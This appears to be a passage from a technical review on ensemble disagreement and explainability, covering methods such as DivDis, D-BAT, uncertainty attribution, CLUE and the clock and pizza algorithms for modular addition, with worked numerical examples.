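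Their method, DivDis, trains several heads on a shared trunk. Each head learns to fit the labelled training data, while a penalty pushes the heads to make different predictions on unlabelled data from the setting where people will use the model. In the X-ray example, the unlabelled data would include untreated patients.

Rewarding disagreement alone could produce a useless second head. A head that always gives the opposite of another head's answer on the unlabelled data disagrees as much as possible, yet it relies on the same features. DivDis therefore makes the heads' predictions statistically independent, by minimising

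mutual information between heads = Σ p(a, b) log(p(a, b) / (p(a) × p(b)))

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled inputs for which one head predicts a and the other predicts b, and p(a) and p(b) are the corresponding shares for each head alone. This quantity compares two heads over a whole dataset, whereas the mutual-information measure of disagreement compares ensemble members on one input.

Suppose two features each take the value 1 or −1, and the unlabelled data contain all four combinations equally often. A head that copies the first feature and a head that copies the second agree on half the inputs, and their mutual information is zero. The mutual information is 0.693 nats both for two heads that always agree and for two that always give opposite answers, so the penalty discourages both.

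The penalty works less well when the two cues rarely differ in the unlabelled data. If they are equal in 90% of the inputs, two heads that each copy a different cue have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. Training could then lower the penalty by moving a head away from both cues, even though the heads already use different ones.

DivDis then chooses a head by requesting labels for the inputs on which the heads differ most, much as query by committee does. Lee and colleagues normally used two heads and 16 labels. They report these results:

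- On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background usually matches the type of bird, DivDis improved accuracy on the worst-performing combination of bird and background by more than 15% when nobody had labelled the backgrounds.
- When a misleading cue matched the label in every training example, DivDis with four labels from the new setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128.

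These results show that the heads learned usefully different solutions, but not which cue each head uses, because the extra labels only show which head is more accurate. Lee and colleagues suggest using heat maps of the image regions that affect each head, so that a person can choose between, say, a head that relies on the lung and one that relies on the drain.

Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, train whole networks one after another instead of heads on a shared trunk. A separate network can still learn a cue that a shared trunk would have discarded. Their method, D-BAT, trains the first network normally. It then trains a second network on the same labels and adds a penalty for agreeing with the first on unlabelled inputs. With two classes,

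agreement penalty = −log(p₁(0) × p₂(1) + p₁(1) × p₂(0))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two networks' probabilities for each class. If the first network gives class 1 a probability of 0.9 and the second does too, the penalty is 1.71. If the second gives it 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

For example, a network may recognise African crowned cranes by one simple feature and mistake a porcupine for a crane because it has a similar feature. A second network can disagree about the porcupine only if it recognises cranes in another way, perhaps by the beak and the red throat pouch. Pagliardini and colleagues prove in a simplified setting that the penalty encourages networks to use different features. In a two-dimensional test, the first network learned a simple boundary between the classes and the second learned a more complex one that fitted the same data. Pagliardini and colleagues also report better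 results on shortcut learning and on detecting unfamiliar inputs.

D-BAT doesn't penalise opposite answers, so the objection about a useless second head applies to it more than to DivDis. The choice of unlabelled inputs also matters. In the two-feature example, (1, −1) is a good choice because copying the second feature satisfies both the labels and the penalty. The input (1, 1) is a bad choice because the labels require the networks to agree on it, while the penalty requires them to disagree. Mishra and Liu found the same conflict when training critics to limit a network's error.

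Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that rewarding language models for disagreeing barely improved their pooled predictions. DivDis and D-BAT are instead meant to find one member that works in the new setting. Because they train members to disagree, the amount of disagreement doesn't measure how uncertain an ordinary ensemble would be.

### Dividing the variance among the features

When members disagree about an input, uncertainty attribution tries to divide the uncertainty among the input's features. With linear members, this can be done exactly:

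variance of the predictions = Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ × xⱼ × Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ)

Here xᵢ is the value of feature i, and Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) is the covariance across members between the weights on features i and j. The covariance is negative if members with a larger weight on one feature tend to have a smaller weight on the other. When i and j are the same feature, it is the variance of that feature's weight.

In the two-feature example, A has weights of 1 and 0, and B has weights of 0 and 1. Each weight has a variance of 0.25 across the members, and the covariance between the weights is −0.25.

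| Part of the variance | Input (1, 1) | Input (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| First feature with itself | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second feature with itself | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| The two features together (counted twice) | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0 | 1 |

Only the joint part, for the two features together, differs between the inputs. The members disagree on (1, −1) because the features conflict and the members weight them differently, so neither feature alone causes the disagreement. Dividing the joint part equally assigns 0.5 to each feature for (1, −1) and zero to each for (1, 1), which matches the actual disagreement.

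Neural networks don't have one fixed weight per feature, but researchers can replace xᵢ × wᵢ with the output of a feature attribution method. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (Schiller, Chiaburu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method by Bley and colleagues (2025) that computes the attributions for each member and then their covariance across members. If each member's attributions add up to its prediction, the entries of the covariance matrix add up to the variance of the predictions.

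Schiller and colleagues keep only the diagonal of this matrix, where each feature is paired with itself. This gives one number per feature, which is easy to display. But in the two-feature example, both diagonal entries are 0.25 for both inputs, so the explanation is the same whether the members agree completely or disagree as much as possible. Keeping every pair would avoid this, but a 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs of different pixels, too many for a person to read.

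According to Schiller and colleagues, Bley and colleagues used their method to find features underrepresented in the training data, and retraining on a more complete dataset reduced the uncertainty. This is good evidence that the method can be useful, because the explanation led to a change that worked.

### Shapley values of entropy

Shapley values account for joint effects by considering every order in which the features could be revealed. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in some quantity, across these orders, when that feature is revealed. To explain disagreement, the quantity can be the variance of the members' predictions, averaged over typical values of the features still hidden.

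For the input (1, −1), the average variance is zero before either feature is revealed, because the features are always equal in the training data and the members agree there. Once the first feature is known to be 1, the second is filled in separately and is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the average variance is 0.5. Revealing that the second feature is −1 raises it to 1. Each feature therefore adds 0.5 in either order. For (1, 1), revealing one feature raises the variance to 0.5 and revealing the other brings it back to zero, so each feature's average contribution is zero. In this example, the Shapley values give the same result as splitting the joint part equally.

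Koenen, Battistin and colleagues (2026), in *A Hierarchy of Entropy-Shapley Games for Multivariate Predictive Uncertainty*, build on InfoSHAP, a method from 2023 that uses the entropy of the model's prediction as the quantity. They extend it to models that predict several connected outcomes, such as the weather on successive days, and compute Shapley values for three kinds of entropy:

- the entropy of each outcome separately
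- the entropy of each outcome given the earlier ones
- the entropy of all the outcomes together.

Computing Shapley values for each prediction separately can miss a feature's effect on their joint uncertainty. Suppose a model gives rain a 50% chance on each of two days. If a weather system is moving slowly, both days will have the same weather. If it is moving fast, the days are independent. The entropy for each day is 0.693 nats at either speed, so speed has a Shapley value of zero for each day. But the entropy for the two days together is 0.693 nats with a slow system and 1.386 with a fast one. If the two speeds are equally common, the average is 1.040, so a slow system has a Shapley value of −0.347 for the joint forecast.

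Koenen and colleagues prove that the values for the joint entropy equal the sum of the values for each outcome given the earlier outcomes. In the example, all of the −0.347 comes from the second day, because the first day's weather then predicts it perfectly. They apply the method to several forecasting models, including Chronos-T5, a general time-series model.

Predictive entropy includes noise as well as missing knowledge. A feature can have a large Shapley value because it makes the outcome more random, even if all the members of an ensemble would agree on the probabilities. Koenen and colleagues want to help planners tell volatile conditions from a lack of historical data, but attributing total entropy to the features isn't enough for that. Attributing the members' disagreement to the features would come closer, though disagreement is an imperfect measure of missing knowledge.

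### Finding a small change that removes the uncertainty

In *Getting a CLUE*, Antorán, Bhatt and colleagues (2020) explain a model's uncertainty about an input by looking for a similar input about which the model is much more certain. For a badly written digit, their method, CLUE, might return the same digit with its lower part corrected.

Searching over all possible pixel values doesn't work well, because small, meaningless changes can also make a network confident. CLUE therefore uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks trained on ordinary data. The encoder compresses an input into a short code, and the decoder turns a code back into a realistic input. The search has four steps:

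1. Encode the uncertain input.
2. Decode the code, and compute the model's uncertainty about the result plus a penalty for its distance from the original input.
3. Adjust the code to reduce this total, and repeat step 2, for at most 35 rounds.
4. Compare the final result with the original input and highlight the features that changed.

The search works with any smooth measure of uncertainty, including disagreement alone. In the two-feature example, realistic inputs have equal features. Starting from (1, −1), changing either the second feature to 1 or the first to −1 gives an input on which the members agree. The two changes are equally small, and an engineer who saw only one might conclude that a single feature caused the disagreement. Antorán and colleagues repeat the search from slightly different starting codes to find alternative explanations.

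The autoencoder can also affect the explanation. When Antorán and colleagues used one that was too simple, encoding and decoding an unclear digit was enough to greatly reduce the model's uncertainty. The highlighted changes then included details that the autoencoder couldn't reproduce, whether or not those details had made the model uncertain. More capable autoencoders gave explanations with fewer unnecessary changes.

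Antorán and colleagues made ten comparisons of CLUE with two other methods, one for each kind of uncertainty on each of five datasets. They scored how much uncertainty each method removed and how little it changed the input. CLUE did best in four comparisons, including both on digit images. U-FIDO, which replaces selected features with typical values, also did best in four, mostly on datasets with few features. These results are more mixed than the paper suggests when it states that CLUE outperforms the baselines.

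Their user study is more favourable to CLUE. Participants saw one example about which the model was uncertain and one about which it was certain, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The study compared four ways of obtaining the certain example, with ten participants for each. All were graduate students in machine learning, and each answered 18 questions. They were right 82% of the time when CLUE generated the certain example, 62% when a person chose a similar one, 62% when it was picked at random and 53% when it came from following the slope of the uncertainty. CLUE helped people predict the model's uncertainty, at least on the two small tabular datasets used. The study didn't test whether participants could identify the cues the model had learned.

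### Testing uncertainty attributions

Nobody knows the right attribution for a real network, so researchers have to test attributions indirectly. Schiller and colleagues propose five criteria:

- Correctness: removing the features with the highest attributions should reduce the uncertainty.
- Consistency: repeating the calculation on the same input with another seed should give a similar result.
- Continuity: a small change to the input should not change the attributions much.
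- Compactness: the attribution should be concentrated on a few features.
- Conveyance: adding uncertainty to a feature should increase its attribution.

They tested conveyance in two ways. First, they distorted a feature and checked whether it rose in the ranking. Second, they calculated approximately how dropout should affect the attributions and compared the result with the observed attributions.

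The results below are for a network that predicts wine quality from 11 chemical measurements, with dropout masks as the submodels. Layer-wise relevance propagation, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient use the network's weights or gradients. Sampled Shapley values and LIME test the network on randomly altered inputs.

| Test | Relevance propagation | Integrated Gradients | Input × Gradient | Sampled Shapley values | LIME |
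|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness (lower is better) | 1.115 | 1.119 | 1.124 | 1.219 | 1.209 |
| Consistency (rank correlation) | 0.961 | 0.967 | 0.966 | 0.005 | 0.128 |
| Continuity (lower is better) | 24.1 | 25.9 | 26.2 | 4.5 | 510.4 |
| Compactness (lower is better) | 1.722 | 1.704 | 1.695 | 2.378 | 2.356 |
| Conveyance, distorted feature (higher is better) | 0.715 | 0.719 | 0.719 | −0.498 | −2.012 |
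| Conveyance, calculated effect (rank correlation) | 0.875 | 0.899 | 0.689 | 0.041 | 0.156 |

The three methods based on weights or slopes did better than sampled Shapley values and LIME on nearly every test. Sampled Shapley values and LIME draw new random inputs for each submodel, so their attributions vary even if the submodels are identical, and Bley's method counts this variation as uncertainty. The poor results therefore apply to combining sampled attributions across submodels, not to exact Shapley values.

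The criteria conflict most clearly for sampled Shapley values. They scored best on continuity, but repeating the calculation on the same input gave an almost unrelated ranking. Their attributions were also spread almost evenly over the features, with a compactness score close to the maximum of 2.398. This may explain the good continuity score, since nearly uniform attributions can be stable without being informative.

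The two tests of conveyance also disagreed, with almost no correlation between their scores for individual inputs. On images of handwritten digits, inverting the colours of a patch should have raised its attribution ranking, but lowered it for every method. Yet several of the same methods closely matched the calculated effect of dropout. Schiller and colleagues conclude that the tests measure different aspects of conveyance, but the result on digits could also mean that inverting colours is a poor test.

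A method can score well on conveyance partly because of how the test distorts the data. Schiller and colleagues distorted each wine measurement by setting it to four standard deviations above its mean. If the ensemble members are linear, the diagonal attribution of a feature is xᵢ² times the variance of its weight, so an extreme value raises the attribution whether or not the weight is unusually uncertain.

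The test of correctness has a different weakness, which is that removing a feature can produce an input unlike anything in the training data and so create new uncertainty. The attribution methods largely agreed about which inputs had high correctness scores on the wine quality data (a rank correlation of 0.82) but hardly agreed on the digits data (0.04). Schiller and colleagues therefore advise using several tests together and call for better tests of correctness.

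They also compared dropout with dropconnect, which switches off individual weights instead of whole units. Dropconnect did better on correctness and usually matched the calculated effect more closely. However, they applied dropconnect only to the last layer and dropout to all the fully connected layers, so the comparison isn't a fair test. Deep ensembles took too much computation to include, so the results provide little evidence about attributing disagreement between separately trained networks, which can differ much more in the cues they have learned.

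Attributions may also be least reliable on the inputs where members disagree most. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne, 2026) measured disagreement between decision trees, dropout masks or resampled models on four tabular datasets, then tested whether adding noise to the inputs changed the ranking of the features. On inputs with high disagreement, the rankings were much less stable and the attributions were less faithful to the model. Experiments on photographs of tomato leaves gave similar results.

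Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using a more thorough attribution method or giving no explanation when disagreement is high. Withholding explanations would avoid misleading users about a prediction, but it would remove attributions for the inputs where someone tracing the disagreement needs them most. A more thorough method could reduce the noise in each member's attributions, so that the remaining differences are more likely to reflect different cues.

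## Whether disagreement explains a model's internal reasoning

Suppose a hospital uses one network to estimate the chance that a patient has breast cancer, and has trained four others from different seeds to measure disagreement. For a 30-year-old patient, the network in use gives 0.7 and the others give 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Her doctor might ask why the ensemble's estimate for her is uncertain, why training allowed such different answers, or how the network in use produced 0.7.

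Disagreement is most helpful for explaining the ensemble's uncertainty. Researchers can look for the kinds of patient for whom disagreement is high and then test a possible cause. For example, if the training data include few young women, adding data from more of them should bring the five estimates closer together. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues emphasise that disagreement shows only the part of the uncertainty that the members don't share, so this explanation is incomplete.

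The five estimates also show that training didn't determine a single answer, since the same data and procedure produced all of them. They don't show what was left undetermined. The networks may rely on different cues, as in the example of two features that are always equal in training, or they may weigh the same cues slightly differently.

One network calculated the estimate of 0.7, and its calculation would have been the same if the hospital had never trained the other four. The debate is about whether disagreement among the five networks can still help explain that calculation.

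### Uncertainty as a form of transparency

In *Uncertainty as a Form of Transparency*, Bhatt, Antorán and colleagues (2020) point out that most research on making models transparent had tried to explain their behaviour. They argue that explanations aren't enough, because a person can understand why a model gave an answer and still not know whether the model has learned enough to answer well.

The running example is breast cancer diagnosis. Explanations of the results for a 30-year-old woman and a 60-year-old woman might both list a lump and a family history. If the training data contain few young patients, the ensemble members should disagree more about the younger woman. The doctor then learns that her result is less certain, which the explanations leave out, and could order another test.

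This benefit depends on calibration. Bhatt and colleagues describe a system that refers a case to a doctor whenever it estimates a chance of error above 5%. Overestimating that chance wastes the doctor's time, and underestimating it means patients get the wrong treatment. They conclude that a model with badly calibrated uncertainty isn't transparent, since it gives people false information. Even deep ensembles are often badly calibrated on unfamiliar data.

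Bhatt and colleagues present uncertainty as a complement to explanation. Their argument is good, and it doesn't depend on disagreement revealing how a model calculates its answer. They come closest to a stronger claim when they suggest using CLUE to check whether the reasons for a model's uncertainty match people's intuitions. But CLUE searches for changes to the input that would make the model more certain, so it looks for the source of the uncertainty, not the steps behind the prediction.

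### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the outcome, such as "the bank would have approved your loan if you earned 5,000 more". The usual method searches for an input that gets the desired prediction at the lowest cost:

cost = λ × distance from the original input + (1 − λ) × share of features changed

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between keeping changes small and keeping them few. The smallest change by this measure can be unrealistic, or can depend on a quirk of the model that means nothing to a person.

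*Uncertainty Quantification as a Principled Foundation for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Sokol, Thies and Hüllermeier, 2025) proposes using uncertainty to choose better counterfactuals, such as an example that shows a rejected applicant what would have been approved. It splits uncertainty in the standard way into the average entropy of the members' predictions and mutual information, which measures their disagreement. High average entropy suggests that similar applicants get both outcomes, so the example wouldn't be a clear case of approval. High disagreement suggests that the training data contain few similar applicants.

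Suppose three ensemble members give approval probabilities of 0.90, 0.88 and 0.92 if an applicant's income rises by 5,000, and 0.99, 0.95 and 0.30 if the applicant instead takes on a very large debt. Both averages are above 0.5, so a search that used only the average could recommend the debt if it were the smaller change. A search that penalised disagreement would favour the higher income. That advice is also more likely to stay valid if the bank retrains its model, because the new model will resemble another member of the ensemble.

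Sokol and colleagues tested one version that uses only uncertainty and another that also uses distance. Both were highly competitive with existing methods on tabular data, despite being much simpler. However, the uncertainty depends on the kind of model. Linear classifiers may all agree about a point far from any data, while more flexible classifiers disagree about it, so low disagreement doesn't guarantee that a counterfactual is realistic.

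A counterfactual also describes only how the output changes with the input, and many different calculations could produce the same change. Sokol and colleagues say explanation methods that operate independently of a model can't accurately capture how it makes decisions. Taking uncertainty into account can make a counterfactual more reliable as advice, but it still doesn't describe the model's calculation.

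### What a contrast between models can show

Disagreement between models best explains their behaviour when the comparison resembles a controlled experiment. Suppose an engineer trains 50 loan models with applicants' postcodes and 50 without, and keeps everything else the same. If nearly all the models with postcodes reject an applicant and nearly all the others accept her, then including postcodes caused the difference. The engineer needs many models of each kind because, as Jordan found, tiny changes to a training run can flip individual predictions.

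Disagreement between ensemble members shows what the result of training depends on, such as the random seed in a deep ensemble. But an applicant rejected by one of the networks probably wants to know which of her details led that network to reject her. Finding out requires changing those details and running the same network again.

Researchers can also compare explanations of an ensemble's members. *A 6 or a 9?* (2025) examines many models with similar performance and reports that their explanations were diverse. This is a good reason not to treat one model's explanation as the only pattern in the data. But this information comes from explaining each model separately, and two models can have different explanations even when they give the same answer.

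None of these positions holds that disagreement between ensemble members reveals how any one member reasons, and nobody seems to have defended that stronger claim in print. It is still worth examining because people can easily make the inference by accident, as with the COMPAS models that disagreed about one person.

### Matching answers and matching steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps also match the model's activations at each layer, over some range of inputs.

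Two programs can add up the whole numbers from 1 to n in different ways. One uses a loop, so for n = 4 it goes through the running totals 1, 3, 6 and 10. The other uses the formula n(n + 1)/2, so it multiplies 4 by 5 to get 20 and then halves it. The programs never disagree for any positive whole number n. A description of the loop is therefore a behaviourally faithful explanation of the formula program, even though it gets every step of the calculation wrong.

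Two models can disagree even when they use the same method. Suppose two classifiers calculate the same score for each input, but one answers "yes" from 0.49 upwards and the other from 0.51. They disagree on every input that scores at least 0.49 but less than 0.51, although their calculations are identical up to the final comparison. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, they disagree on 2% of inputs. If every input scores 0.50, they disagree on all of them. The classifiers are the same in both cases, so the amount of disagreement can't measure how differently they work.

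Testing more inputs can prove that the two programs differ somewhere. For n = −3, the loop has nothing to add and returns 0, while the formula gives (−3 × −2)/2 = 3. Stress tests of neural networks work on the same principle. But nobody could work out from the answers 0 and 3 alone that one program uses a loop. A tester is also much more likely to try a negative number after guessing how the programs might work.

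### Two ways to add on a circle

Trained networks can also give identical answers by different methods. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to add two numbers modulo 59, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Clocks add modulo 12, so three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock.

Many of the networks represent the numbers as points around a circle, but they use the points differently. The clock algorithm adds angles. On a 12-hour clock, 10 is at 300° and 3 is at 90°. Their sum, 390°, points in the same direction as 30°, the position of 1.

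The pizza algorithm instead finds the midpoint between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which slice of the circle the midpoint is in. This fails when the numbers are opposite each other. The midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, but the sums are 8 and 10.

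Zhong and colleagues found that a network with ordinary attention, which lets it multiply inputs together, used the clock algorithm, while one with constant attention used the pizza algorithm. When they varied the strength of attention and the width of the network, the algorithm the networks tended to use changed abruptly. Both algorithms can reach perfect accuracy, so two networks can use different algorithms and never disagree about an answer.

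The raw scores do differ. For inputs a and b and a possible answer c, they are approximately

clock score = cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza score = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where w sets the angle between consecutive numbers. The extra factor in the pizza score gets close to zero as the inputs get close to opposite each other. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%.

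The work of Zhong and colleagues partly supports learning about a model from its outputs. They treat a strong dependence of the correct answer's score on a − b as the decisive sign of the pizza algorithm, and they can measure this dependence without looking inside the network. But they measure it on one network over all its inputs, and they can interpret it because they know what each algorithm predicts. A disagreement score would show that two networks differ in confidence about certain pairs of numbers, but explaining the difference would still require discovering that the pizza algorithm uses midpoints.

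### When two algorithms count as different

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one algorithm. It calls this algorithm the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem, after a theorem about recovering a number from its remainders. For example, the numbers that have remainder 3 when divided by 7 are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the numbers that have remainder 10 when divided by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 on both lists is 10.

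Each neuron in these networks responds to a set of answers that are close together on its own rearrangement of the circle, and the correct answer gets the most combined support from the neurons. After McCracken and colleagues corrected for these rearrangements, neurons from clock and pizza networks looked much the same. The researchers compare the two circuits to programs that carry out the same search with different data structures.

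Whether two members reason differently can therefore depend on how much detail the description includes. The loop and the formula also do the same thing if the description is only "adds the numbers from 1 to n". Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that people can interpret a network only at some chosen level of precision, and that the right level depends on what the explanation is for.

Disagreement can't settle the dispute, because two networks that answer every input correctly never disagree, whichever description of them is better. If McCracken and colleagues are right, an abstract explanation of one network may hold for others trained on the same task. Researchers could then study one ensemble member to learn about another, but they would have to examine neurons to establish that the same explanation holds for both. The evidence comes from a very simple task on which researchers can test every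 possible input, and language models may have much less in common with each other.

### The other members are not the deployed model

Fumanal-Idocin, Fernandez-Peralta and Andreu-Perez (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Dynamic Feature Selection with Uncertainty Quantification*, keep the two jobs separate. Their method chooses which information to collect next about a case, such as which medical test to order. When people need to understand the model, one primary model makes the decision and supplies the explanation, and auxiliary models serve only to measure uncertainty:

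uncertainty = average KL divergence from the auxiliary predictions to the primary prediction

Suppose the primary model gives a diagnosis a probability of 0.9, and two auxiliary models give it 0.9 and 0.5. The divergences are 0 and 0.511 nats, so the uncertainty is about 0.26. If an engineer retrains the second auxiliary model so that it also gives 0.9, the uncertainty falls to zero. The primary model's calculation hasn't changed, so the score can't describe it. Fumanal-Idocin and colleagues avoid averaging the models in this situation because that would obscure the logic of the decision.

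The same problem affects attempts to identify an unusual member. *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026) measures each model's dissent as one minus its average similarity to the other models, and finds that the most divergent model changes when the panel changes. If two models answer "yes" and a third answers "no", the third is the outlier. If another model that answers "no" replaces one of the first two, the model that still answers "yes" becomes the outlier, even though its answer has not changed.

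*Predicting Multi-View Rashomon Representation* (2026), however, reports that one model's internal representation of an input can be used to predict how much several models' representations of that input will differ. This held for six choices of the model used for prediction. Disagreement between models may therefore reflect something already present inside each one, such as a sign that the input is unusual.

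Even if ensemble disagreement can be predicted from a model's activations, the model may not use that information. Ayonrinde and Jaburi list three conditions for saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, removing that information must make the model worse at its task, and inserting activations from another input must be able to mislead the model about the property. Successful prediction is evidence only for the first condition. To show that the information affects the answer, researchers would have to remove it and see whether the answer changes.

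### When the disagreeing parts produce the output

The objection about other members doesn't apply if all the members help to produce the answer. If the hospital reports the average of its five estimates, 0.44, the disagreement is part of an accurate explanation, because the five estimates are the last step before the average. Ayonrinde and Jaburi make the related point that explaining a single model may not be enough to understand a system that uses an ensemble.

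*A 6 or a 9?* uses Shapley values to measure how much an ensemble's output depends on each of its base models, and finds that one of them, Model 13, became relatively more important whenever the models disagreed. This helps explain how the ensemble combines its members, but not how Model 13 reached its own answer.

Tracing the combined answer back to the input can be hard even if every member is simple. With a single decision tree, a program can find the fewest features that must change to flip the answer by checking each leaf, the end point of a path through the tree. Five trees with ten leaves each have up to 100,000 combinations of leaves. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) proves that this problem is W[1]-hard for an ensemble of k trees, so computer scientists don't expect to find a method that stays fast as trees are added.

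Disagreement among the parts of one network is better suited to explaining internal reasoning than disagreement among separate models, because the parts contribute to the same calculation. But comparing their outputs can mislead, because an early layer's readout may be distorted and very different expert outputs can add up to the same total. A part can also disagree strongly with the others without determining the answer.

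To explain a network's answer, a researcher needs to know each part's effect on the total score, which the amount of disagreement between the parts doesn't show. Suppose three parts add 2.0, 1.5 and −1.0 to the score for cancer, and the network reports cancer if the total is above zero. The total is 2.5. The third part disagrees most with the others, but switching it off only raises the score to 3.5. Switching off the first part leaves 0.5, still above zero. The answer changes only if both positive parts are off.

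### Switching parts off

Disagreement between parts of a model could become an explanation if it led to a prediction that an experiment confirmed. A researcher would say what each part contributes, predict how the model's answers will change if they switch one part off or replace its output, and then run the experiment. They should predict which answers will stay the same as well as which will change, because damaging a network almost anywhere will change some answers.

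Zhong and colleagues ran an experiment much like this. Their constant-attention network contains several circles, each with a different angle between consecutive numbers, and runs a copy of the pizza algorithm on each. The pizza formula predicts which pairs of numbers each copy will handle poorly. The table gives the factor |cos(w(a − b)/2)| for three of the circles, labelled by how many positions apart 0 and 1 are. A value near zero means the copy barely distinguishes the right answer from the wrong ones.

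| Difference between the two inputs | 17 positions | 3 positions | 44 positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |

The network has to rely mainly on the first of these circles for 30 + 20, where the difference is 10, and mainly on the second for 30 + 28.

To test this, Zhong and colleagues removed everything from the network's representation of the numbers except one circle. Accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular differences between the inputs, as the formula predicts. With three circles, accuracy was 91.4%. The clock algorithm has no such weak points. In the network that used it, accuracy with one circle didn't depend on the difference between the inputs, and accuracy with three circles was 100%.

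This explanation of how copies inside one network correct one another's errors is convincing, but the researchers reached it by working out the algorithm, not by measuring disagreement. The algorithm then explains why the copies would give different answers to 30 + 20. Someone who had measured only the disagreement would have known that some sums are harder for some copies, but not why.

Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025), in *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, apply a similar test to single neurons, which they interpret as reasons for or against an answer. They record a neuron's activation on a set of labelled images, then give each image a weight of e raised to that activation. The neuron's strength as a reason for "this is a 3" is

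strength = ½ × log(odds of a 3 with the weights / odds of a 3 without them)

For example, suppose two of four images show a 3, and the neuron's activation is 1 on those and 0 on the others. The odds of a 3 rise from 1 to e, or about 2.72, so the strength is 0.5. A negative strength means the neuron counts against the digit. Two neurons conflict when one counts for a digit and the other counts against it, much like ensemble members that disagree.

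In a digit classifier with over 99% accuracy, Hornischer and Leitgeb chose the 20 neurons in one layer that count most strongly against the correct digit. They expected that pushing each neuron's activation in the opposite direction would change the answer, and it did every time for nine of the ten digits. In a harder test, they tried to make the classifier choose a particular wrong digit by changing the 20 neurons that count most strongly for it. This worked about 60% of the time for seven of the digits and less well for 3, 4 and 9.

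The harder test is better evidence, because large changes to 20 neurons might disrupt a correct answer whichever neurons were chosen. It shows that the strengths partly reflect what the neurons do, although the many failures mean that they are far from a complete account. The predictions were also based on the strength of each neuron, so neither experiment tests disagreement directly. A direct test would use the amount of conflict between the parts to predict which answers will change when one part is turned off, and check whether this works better than using each part's contribution alone.

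Correctly predicting what happens when a head is removed doesn't necessarily explain the network's reasoning. If two heads have the cancelling offsets that Jeffares and colleagues describe, removing either one shifts the average forecast. This shift is easy to predict, but it gives no information about how the network uses the weather data.

### Disagreement between explanation methods

Explanations of a single model can also disagree, which is a separate problem from ensemble disagreement. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use methods such as LIME and Shapley values. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen them disagree. One had seen a past bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

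Krishna and colleagues propose six measures of this disagreement. The simplest is

feature agreement = number of features in both top-k lists / k

If one method ranks income, debt and age highest and another ranks debt, income and postcode highest, their feature agreement is 2/3. Rank agreement, a stricter measure, also requires the shared features to be in the same positions, so it is zero here.

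Two methods of explaining a single model can disagree and both be correct, because they measure different things about the same calculation. Suppose a model's score is 2 × income + debt, and an applicant has an average income and a debt 3 units above average. A method based on slopes ranks income first, because a one-unit change in income affects the score twice as much as a one-unit change in debt. Shapley values rank debt first, because it adds 3 to the applicant's score compared with the average applicant, while income adds nothing.

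In other cases, at least one explanation is wrong, and data scientists seem to have no good way to tell which. When Krishna and colleagues showed 24 of them pairs of conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. Even if the explanations had agreed, both could have been wrong, since two methods can share a flaw just as two models can.

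Researchers who explain the members of an ensemble can easily confuse disagreement between the models with disagreement between the explanation methods. If someone explained one loan model with slopes and an identical copy with Shapley values, the first could seem to rely on income and the second on debt.
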